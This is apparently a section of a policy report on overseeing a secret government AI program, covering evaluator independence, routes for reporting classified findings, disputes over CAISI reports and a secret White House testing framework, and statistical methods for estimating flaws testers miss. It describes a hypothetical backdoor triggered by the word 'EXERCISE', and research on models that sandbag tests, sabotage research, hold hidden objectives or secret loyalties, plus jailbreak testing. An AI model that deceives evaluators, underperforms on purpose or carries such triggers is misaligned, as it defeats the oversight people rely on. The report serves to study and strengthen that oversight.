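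In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety of civilian reactors, and a new research agency, which took over development and the weapons work. The research agency later became part of the Energy Department, which still largely regulates nuclear safety at its own weapons sites. Congress created an outside safety board for those sites in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. The reform therefore separated promotion from regulation for civilian reactors but left the secret weapons work mostly as it was, and a secret AI program would have more in common with the weapons work.

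The commission had also shown how an agency can use clearances against an adviser. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer chaired its scientific advisory committee, which opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Four years later the commission suspended his clearance and included that opposition in its charges. In 1954 it ruled against him on the grounds of his character and associations, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Letting the contract lapse would have kept him away from secrets just as well, but the public decision also warned other advisers.

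### Four safeguards, in order of support

1. A separate budget has the strongest support. Shaw controlled the regulators' research money, and Hegseth could weaken the test director without taking away any legal powers. A separate line in the budget is not enough, because the test director had one. Congress should pay the evaluators through a body outside the department that runs the program, and bar that department from moving the money. If it set their budget at 1% of the program's spending, a $10 billion program would provide $100 million, more than the $76 million that 216 evaluators might cost. Congress could still cut the money, but it would have to do so itself.

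2. Outside appointment comes next, mostly because of JASON. It kept control of its membership at the price of losing its main sponsor, and was still able to contradict the NNSA seven years later. The National Academies could nominate a secret program's evaluators, with managers allowed to object only on security grounds and in writing. Groups that choose their own members tend to pick people like themselves, as JASON did with physicists, so other bodies should fill some of the places.

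3. An appeal against loss of clearance is essential, but these records contain no example of one working well. Oppenheimer had weeks of hearings before a board that the commission itself had picked, and lost. Executive Order 12968 now entitles people to written reasons and an appeal to a panel of at least three, but the agency's head appoints the panel. Evaluators need a panel outside the agency, a decision within about a month, and full pay while they wait. The appeal should also cover removal from a compartment. Managers can present that as a change in someone's need to know, which the ordinary appeals generally do not cover.

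4. Fixed terms have the least support. The test director has none, but Hegseth's cuts would have done as much damage to a director with ten years left to serve. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump removed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving any such reason. Fixed terms would therefore offer little protection from a president determined to remove an evaluator, though they might restrain a program manager. They should also be nonrenewable, so that nobody spends the last year of a term trying to please the person who decides on the next one.

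## Reporting findings that cannot be published

Evaluators with secure jobs and budgets still have to get someone to act on what they find. Testers can often go public if a company ignores them. In a secret program that could be a crime, so a finding has to reach someone who is allowed to see it, can understand it and has the power to stop the work. Hardly anyone outside the program meets all three conditions.

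### One finding, five routes

Suppose the red team in the EXERCISE example finally gets the training records and learns that the model invents security scans whenever "EXERCISE" appears in a file's header. By now the model is defending military networks. The team leader wants it taken offline for six weeks of retraining. The program manager prefers to tell staff to avoid the word, which wouldn't stop an attacker from adding it deliberately.

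| Route | Who may know | Who could understand the finding | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program management | People approved for the compartment | The program's own engineers | The manager, the department's head or the president |
| Inspector general | The inspector general and the investigators the program admits | Mostly auditors and lawyers, with few AI specialists | Nobody in the office, which can only recommend |
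| Congress | About a dozen members, for the most restricted programs | A few cleared staff at most | Congress as a whole, by law or by cutting the money |
| Courts | A judge, if anyone can bring a case | Usually nobody, unless the judge appoints an expert | The judge |
| Protected whistleblowing | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Whoever those offices employ | Nobody directly |

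**Program management** is the fastest route and has the most expertise, but the manager may also have the most to lose from a delay. Before a federal computer system goes into service, a named official must sign a document accepting the remaining security risks. A secret program could adapt this rule by giving its manager ten days to fix a serious flaw, take the model offline, or persuade an official outside the program to sign for the risk. The official might still decide badly, but the manager could no longer suppress a finding by not replying.

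An inspector general can demand documents and interview staff. An inspector general who finds a particularly serious problem reports it to the department's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. The defense secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president's power to remove inspectors general is a bigger weakness. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

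Congress normally gets reports on special access programs through its defense committees. For the most restricted programs, the secretary of defense can waive this requirement and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few members who knew about an NSA warrantless surveillance program. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. The program continued, and the public learned of it from the New York Times more than two years later.

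A senator who heard about the EXERCISE flaw would be in much the same position. The manager would say that staff now avoided the word, and the senator would have nobody to ask whether that was enough. Congress could deal with this by requiring two or three cleared technical staff to attend every such briefing.

Secret programs are hard to challenge in court, because a person who sues has to show that the program harmed them, and people who were harmed seldom know it. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force keep an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash, without any judge reading it. The report, released decades later, described poor maintenance and contained few secrets, if any.

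Judges can do more when a program has a standing duty to report to them. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules on phone records for more than two years. Of the 17,835 phone numbers the NSA was automatically checking against new records, only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. In March the judge made the agency get approval for nearly every search until it had fixed the problem. The court could act without a lawsuit, but it hadn't noticed the violations until the government's own lawyers did.

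**Protected whistleblowing** lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about policy, which is how the manager could describe the argument over EXERCISE. A complaint can also be held back despite the deadlines. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees got it only after the inspector general told them it existed. Retaliation is illegal, but the remedies are mostly within the executive branch.

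A secret program should therefore report serious findings without relying on someone brave enough to complain. It could automatically send every such finding, in the evaluators' own words, to the inspector general and to the cleared technical staff in Congress. Reporting the flaw would then be part of the team leader's job, and the manager would have to explain the decision to people outside the program.

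### Prepublication review

People who enter the most sensitive compartments usually agree to lifelong *prepublication review*, in which officials screen what they want to publish. It can cover books, papers, talks and blog posts that touch on the secret work. The Supreme Court upheld the system in 1980 in a case against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. Snepp had to hand over his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets.

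Suppose an interpretability researcher spends two years in the program and, after leaving, wants to publish a method for finding backdoors in open-weight models. She developed it from public work, but it resembles a classified test, so the reviewers ask the program for an opinion. Such reviews can take long enough for several new frontier models to come out. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited 11 months for the review of one book. While the researcher waits, someone without a clearance publishes the same idea. She may then move to a topic further from what she knows best, and the public field loses her expertise as well as the secret findings.

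Reviewers who work for the program are more likely to approve praise of it than criticism. They may honestly see more danger in a sentence about a failure than in one about a success. An outside reviewer, a 30-day deadline and written reasons that tie each objection to a specific secret would help. So would agreeing on publishable subjects before the researcher joins. Classified journals and conferences exist, but a university hiring committee cannot see the work presented there, so the program would also need cleared academics who could vouch for the researcher's work.

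### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, attributes the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

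In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he also pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

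ABC News later overstated the halt by describing CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the center's publications shows three model assessments since the halt, all of Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Those assessments still contain information about American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 17, 2026) compares how far each model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test. More than a month after the halt, CAISI published hacking scores for a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

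The next assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), disclosed less. Its text gives only average results for the leading American models and does not name them. In a simulated attack on a company network, those models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Readers can see the size of the American lead but not which company's model is best at hacking.

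The list includes no assessment since June devoted to an American model. However, the last one listed is a joint test with the British institute from around the end of 2024, so CAISI had rarely published such assessments even before the halt. Outsiders don't know what it would have published this summer. The most likely loss is its work on Fable 5's safeguards, because the public knows of CAISI's favorable verdict only from Anthropic.

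Fear of misuse does not fully explain this pattern. The GLM-5.2 report says the model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved writing working attacks. Anyone can download that model, and nobody can recall it, so a hacker could use the finding immediately. A finding about a closed American model would often be less useful to a hacker, since the company could fix the flaw first. Officials may have reasoned that everyone could test the Chinese models anyway, or they may mainly have wanted to protect American companies and the government's own advantage.

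CAISI has also kept publishing guidance. Its October *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises developers on handling incidents in which AI agents act without authorization. The last two of its ten voluntary practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The guidance is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, a description that would also fit a secret government program.

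### The secret framework

The dispute widened in August, when the White House finished its framework for reviewing models before release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who told reporters that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

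*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that secret criteria defeat the purpose of testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. Outsiders who don't know the criteria cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or through political favor. Londoño would still keep secret anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

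Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes large technology companies, objects that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see who is shaping the rules. If companies built harmful capabilities and governments used them, Ibrahim says, "we wouldn't know". In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

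On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the secret US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, but did not request the classified benchmarks. It sued on September 1, and the White House science office soon sent 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

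On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records, totaling 60 pages:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice.
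- Another seven-page record is a draft executive order from May. The government offered it as the record on its legal authority.
- The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model.

The government has a decent reason to withhold the emails, since a list of organizations with access to an unreleased model would tell thieves where to look. Its refusal to release any of the framework is harder to defend, because the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and an official called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified it later, which the rules allow under tighter conditions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

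Secrecy about the rules can also hinder safety work. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators studying OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face cannot know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. OpenAI and METR published long accounts of the incident within about six weeks.

A secret AI program would be even harder to examine through the courts. Protect Democracy knew what to ask for because the White House had announced the framework. Outsiders might never learn enough about a secret program to request its records, and if they did, the agency could refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist.

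### How disclosure can do harm

Secrecy is most justified when a flaw has not yet been fixed. Suppose the program announced only that its model sometimes skips security scans on certain files. A foreign intelligence service could then try thousands of variations on a file until it found that the word EXERCISE triggers the skip. The program might need months to replace every copy of the model, including those on ships and isolated networks. During that time, even a vague warning could help attackers more than the public, which cannot fix the flaw.

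Capability scores can help rivals too, and may persuade another government to spend more. Readers can also combine details that look harmless separately. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Officials cut a reference to a reactor problem from a later edition, and Soviet readers who noticed the deletion learned that the problem mattered.

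This is a good argument for hiding an open flaw, a working attack or a detailed capability score. It gives much less support to hiding who decides, how long they have, or whether they fixed the problems found last year. It also weakens once the program has retired a model and checked that its successor does not share the flaw, because an attacker then gains much less from reading about it.

### Ways to disclose part of a finding

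The program could disclose some information about its findings, but no form of partial disclosure lets many people try the model or use it in ordinary ways, because both require access to the model itself.

| What the program releases | Function of public access it restores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Some evidence for citizens and legislators | Officials can remove the doubts along with the secrets |
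| Count of open and fixed findings | Pressure to fix flaws | A count says little about how serious each flaw is |
| Full findings after a delay | Replication and independent research | They arrive too late to affect the original decision |
| Methods without results | Research, and advice from experts nobody thought to recruit | Outsiders cannot tell how the model did |
| Signed dissent | Evidence that the evaluators disagree, and some pressure | Outsiders cannot judge who is right |

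An **unclassified summary** is the most familiar form, and it can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and a public version that dropped many of the caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that these omissions misrepresented the agencies' judgments. The evaluators should therefore write the summary themselves, and officials should be able to remove secrets but not reword conclusions.

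Publishing a **count** of findings can put pressure on managers without describing any flaw. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the software vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. Critics replied that the figure did not show how long the agency had used them before disclosing them. A program might do better to report that it has 40 serious findings, has fixed 34, and has left the oldest unfixed one open for 210 days. The evaluators would have to decide what counts as fixed, because managers once closed the EXERCISE finding while the flaw was still there.

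Delayed release eventually let outsiders study Skipjack, but that took five years, which is too long for AI. The usual deadline for automatic declassification is 25 years. A program could commit to releasing a finding a year after it retires the affected model, unless an official outside the program signs a specific objection. Researchers could then look for the same flaw in open-weight models, though few could rerun the original experiment unless the program also let them query the retired model.

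CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows how to publish methods while keeping a test secret. It describes one private test as 30 malicious hacking requests, which CAISI tries first alone and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Without seeing the requests, an outsider can tell that 30 is a small number or suggest a kind of attack that is missing. CAISI is also taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. A secret program could likewise publish nearly all its test designs for comment, leaving out only those that would reveal a target or a weakness.

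A **signed dissent** would let evaluators say publicly that they disagree with a decision and have explained why in a classified report. It reveals little if the public already knows that the program exists, but it may achieve little alone. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn of the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act. Few people could act on the warning until Edward Snowden leaked the details two years later. A dissent would have more effect if it automatically triggered a closed hearing within 30 days, attended by the evaluators and cleared technical staff.

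## Estimating what cleared testers missed

When evaluators report 50 flaws, an overseer needs to know whether another five remain or another 500. Seven methods estimate how many remain from things people can count, such as how many tests a team ran or how often two teams found the same flaw. Each method rests on an assumption that could easily be false, so an overseer should ask for estimates from several of them. The numbers in the worked examples are hypothetical unless a source is named.

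### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If a failure happens with probability p each time someone uses a model, the chance that it doesn't appear in one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it doesn't appear in any of n tests is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a hypothetical model fails dangerously once in a million uses.

| Who is looking | Tries | Chance of a noticed failure per try | Chance of finding it |
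|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared team whose tests resemble ordinary use | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% |
| The same team, aiming well | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.99% |
| The same team, with the failure in its blind spot | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |
| The public, reporting 1% of failures | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 63% |

The team's skill can change the answer completely, because experts who know roughly where to look hardly need the public. But an overseer can check how many tests the team ran, not how well it chose them, because p is unknown until someone finds the failure.

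Skill also varies widely between testers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compared 71 people's results with and without AI help. On average, the share of their attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help, but 35 of them found no failures either way. A program that reported only its team's average would hide this variation.

The public's 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures, and the 63% is the chance that somebody reports at least one of them. A cleared team would have the same chance with a million tests that resembled public use, if it noticed every failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calls multiplying uses by the failure rate, as in the table, a first-order approximation because it treats every use as independent. Uses are not always independent, since an attacker who discovers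 the failure will trigger it again on purpose.

### What a clean record allows

If a team runs n tests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p. A team that finds nothing in 100,000 tests can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000. If the program then used the model 10 million times a year, the model could fail up to about 300 times a year.

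The rule works only if the tests resemble real use. In the EXERCISE example, the red team's second round of 400 tasks produced no invented scans, so the rule puts the rate below 0.75%. But none of those tasks contained the word. If the word appeared in 10% of real files and the model invented scans for three-quarters of those files, the real rate would be 7.5%, ten times the supposed maximum.

The team also has to decide in advance how many tests to run. If it keeps checking its estimate and stops when the estimate looks good, the estimate will tend to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a limit on the chance that the next output will show a *kind* of failure nobody has seen before. This limit stays valid however often testers check it.

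The basic idea comes from an older method, the Good-Turing estimate. It estimates the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of tests. If a hypothetical team ran 100,000 tests and 12 kinds of failure had each appeared once, that chance would be about 12 in 100,000.

Li and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 records of people using AI coding agents. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, an undemanding standard. A version that let a cheaper AI judge do most of the labeling needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. Neither version accounts for how severe a failure would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do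 unlimited damage.

### Fifty testers who count as three

Fifty testers who trained together may all miss the same flaw. If r is the correlation between any two testers' results, n testers are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This number falls from n when r = 0 to 1 when r = 1.

A hypothetical team of 50 testers with r = 0.3 counts as about three independent testers. Hiring more people like them barely helps, since even 1,000 would count as only 3.3. If the program instead replaced half the team with 25 people from a completely different background, so that results were correlated within each group but not between them, the 50 would count as about six.

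Repeated runs of one AI tester can fail to reveal what it missed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in 24 medical prediction models. It examined each one three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs gave no more information than 24 would have. All three failures were on the same model, and another ten runs would probably have missed that flaw too.

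A single value of r is a simplification, because r can vary by type of flaw. Security engineers, for example, might have quite different ideas about jailbreaks but all overlook flattery. A program can measure r for flaws that it planted or that some testers found, but not for the types that everybody misses, where r matters most. The formula is also only a rough guide to detection, because it comes from work on averages.

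### Overlap between two teams

Two teams that work separately, as in the procedure for rival red teams, make it possible to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one team finds a flaws, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total number of flaws is a × b/c.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and a second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws. If it also found two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 60 in total. The teams found 50 different flaws between them, so they missed about 10.

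With lists this short, the estimate is unstable. If only 15 flaws had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 25 missed. The teams also need a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same flaw. To decide whether a failure is new, Li and colleagues suggest asking whether the existing fixes would have prevented it.

The method assumes that a flaw one team finds is no easier than average for the other team to find. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find, and shared training increases the overlap. Suppose the hypothetical model also had 40 flaws of a kind that neither team had learned to look for. The teams' lists and the estimate of 60 would stay the same, but the teams would have missed 50 flaws instead of 10. Overseers should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. However, the estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work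 between them, because they have fewer chances to find the same flaws.

### Planted flaws

The overseer can also plant flaws and see how many the testers find. The share of planted flaws they find is their catch rate, and dividing the number of real flaws they found by this rate gives an estimate of the real total. Suppose a team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones. Its catch rate is 60%, so there are probably about 50 real flaws, of which it missed about 20.

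That calculation assumes real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones. Experiments with planted flaws show how much that difficulty can vary.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the hidden objective was to exploit errors in the AI graders that score a model's answers during training. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often. In another test, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a different agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 other planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

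*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that UK AISI and its partners ran. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on tests, and the other three had harmless oddities meant to mislead the testers. In the first round, the testers missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They judged one model in five correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability every time, though it sometimes improved the honest models too.

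*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports much better results with three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. The AI agent had recorded clear evidence against all three. For two of them, the evidence wasn't visible in its summary or average scores because there were thousands of other transcripts, many a little odd. A researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts, which an overseer should also ask to see.

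*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of test models. It planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models. The investigator, an agent running on one of Anthropic's small models, succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| Planted flaw | Testers and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Three human teams with the weights and training data | All three found it |
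| The same | One human team with queries only | Did not find it |
| The same | AI agents with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | Found in 13% of single attempts, and 42% when another agent pooled the findings |
| Taylor and colleagues' five models | 160 person-hours, with access to internals but no retraining | One of five judged correctly |
| The same | 80 more person-hours, with retraining allowed | Two of five judged correctly |
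| Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs and two honest models | One researcher and an AI agent, within two hours | All five judged correctly |
| The same | The agent's own report and scores | One of three saboteurs identified |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models | AI agent with chat only | 35.5% success |
| The same | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% success |

The *AuditBench* average combines very different success rates. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned a behavior by reading documents about it, but did much worse on models that had learned from examples of the behavior. A program could therefore raise its testers' catch rate just by changing how it plants the flaws. People also miss many flaws planted outside the model. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End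 Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors fully identified 17% of the flaws they encountered, and that 48% of the flaws were missed by every auditor.

These games are too small and too varied to provide a catch rate that a secret program could apply to its own testers. The program would have to run its own games on isolated copies of its model. Someone outside the program should plant flaws in several different ways and include some clean copies, so that testers cannot score well by reporting flaws in every copy. Each round needs new flaws because returning testers will already know the old ones. Even a team that finds all 20 planted flaws could have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

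### Forecasting rare behavior

A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may answer it on the thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect perhaps 1,000 queries and estimate, for each, the probability p that the model gives the forbidden answer. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word, which is far cheaper than asking again and again.
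2. Take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict record floods, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use. The chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

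Suppose the most dangerous of 100 hypothetical queries works once in 100 million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If this halving continues with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 should work once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. Testers who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen none of them work.

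When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high. Cleared testers may have an advantage in forecasting because a program can show them word probabilities that companies often withhold from the public.

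But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test it on queries from a different source, which matters because attackers change their approach when one fails. Someone also has to name the behavior first, so the method cannot forecast a failure that nobody has imagined.

Later work tries to measure very small probabilities more efficiently. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift computing effort toward unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs as rare as one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling is impractical.

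A program should also check its forecasts against what happens. Williams and colleagues finalized forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the rates in GPT-5.4's real use. Only 11 of the 20 forecasts were more accurate than a guess that the rate would stay the same. Among the kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate than that guess in 8 of 11 cases. The worst errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

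### Testing a model before the public does

The most direct test is to give the cleared team a commercial model shortly before its release, seal the team's list of flaws, and compare it with what the public later finds. The 30-day reviews under Executive Order 14409 could provide a steady supply of models. The team's catch rate is the share of the flaws found by the public that were also on the team's list.

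Suppose a team lists 55 serious flaws and the developer fixes 10 of them before release. In the next six months, the public finds 40 serious flaws, 28 of which are on the team's list. The team's catch rate is 70%, but with only 40 flaws to go on, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. This estimate leaves out the 10 fixed flaws, which the public never had a chance to find. If the public would have found all 10, the catch rate would be 38 out of 50, or 76%.

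The overlap formula also applies here. Of the flaws the team found, 45 remained at release, so the estimated total is 45 × 40/28, or about 64. The team and the public together found 57 of these, which leaves about seven that neither found.

To keep the comparison fair, the overseer should settle several things before anyone sees the results:

- Which models count. If the program chooses afterward, it can leave out its failures.
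- What counts as the same flaw. A strict rule would score Amazon's way past Fable 5's safeguards as a miss for UK AISI, and a loose one would not.
- Who compares the lists. The judges should not know which side reported which flaw.
- What restrictions apply. The team should have the same people, hours and compartments as it would in the secret program, or the result will be too flattering.

The comparison should also record when each side found a flaw and how serious it was, because a team that caught 70% of the flaws might have missed the 12 worst.

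Williams and colleagues did something similar inside OpenAI. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched real conversations for new types of misbehavior that their earlier tests had missed, and found none. But the same company ran both the tests and the search, and the search was automated, so it may have missed the same things the tests did.

Even a good result might not carry over to a secret model, which could have different abilities and very different users. The public's list is also incomplete. Ordinary users are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger they never type, so a team could find every flaw the public found and still miss the backdoor. The comparison therefore has to be combined with planted flaws, which can directly test whether the team finds backdoors.

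### A scorecard for the overseer

A page of figures is useful only if the overseer knows the assumptions behind each one. NIST argues in its guidance AI 800-3 that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyze the results. Brundage and colleagues go further and want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, for example because the developer has changed the AI model.

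Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. So no scorecard can fully protect against managers who set out to deceive their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would also have a separate body audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. In a secret program, such a body could plant the flaws, keep the sealed lists and check the figures below.

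| Figure to demand | What should come with it | Reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate the tests allow | Number of tests for each kind of task, compared with real use | The tests leave out tasks that the model does every day |
| Effective number of testers | Their backgrounds, their AI tools and the measured correlation | Everyone trained in the same place or used the same model |
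| Estimated flaws that both teams missed | Both original drafts | The teams shared notes before writing them |
| Catch rate on planted flaws | False alarms on clean copies, and who planted the flaws | The program's managers planted them |
| Forecast and actual rates of misbehavior | Proof that the forecasts came first | The program reports only the forecasts that came true |
| Catch rate on models later released | The sealed lists and the rule for matching flaws | The program chose the models afterward |
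| Expiry date | The model version and changes that would end the finding's validity | The program has retrained the model since the tests |
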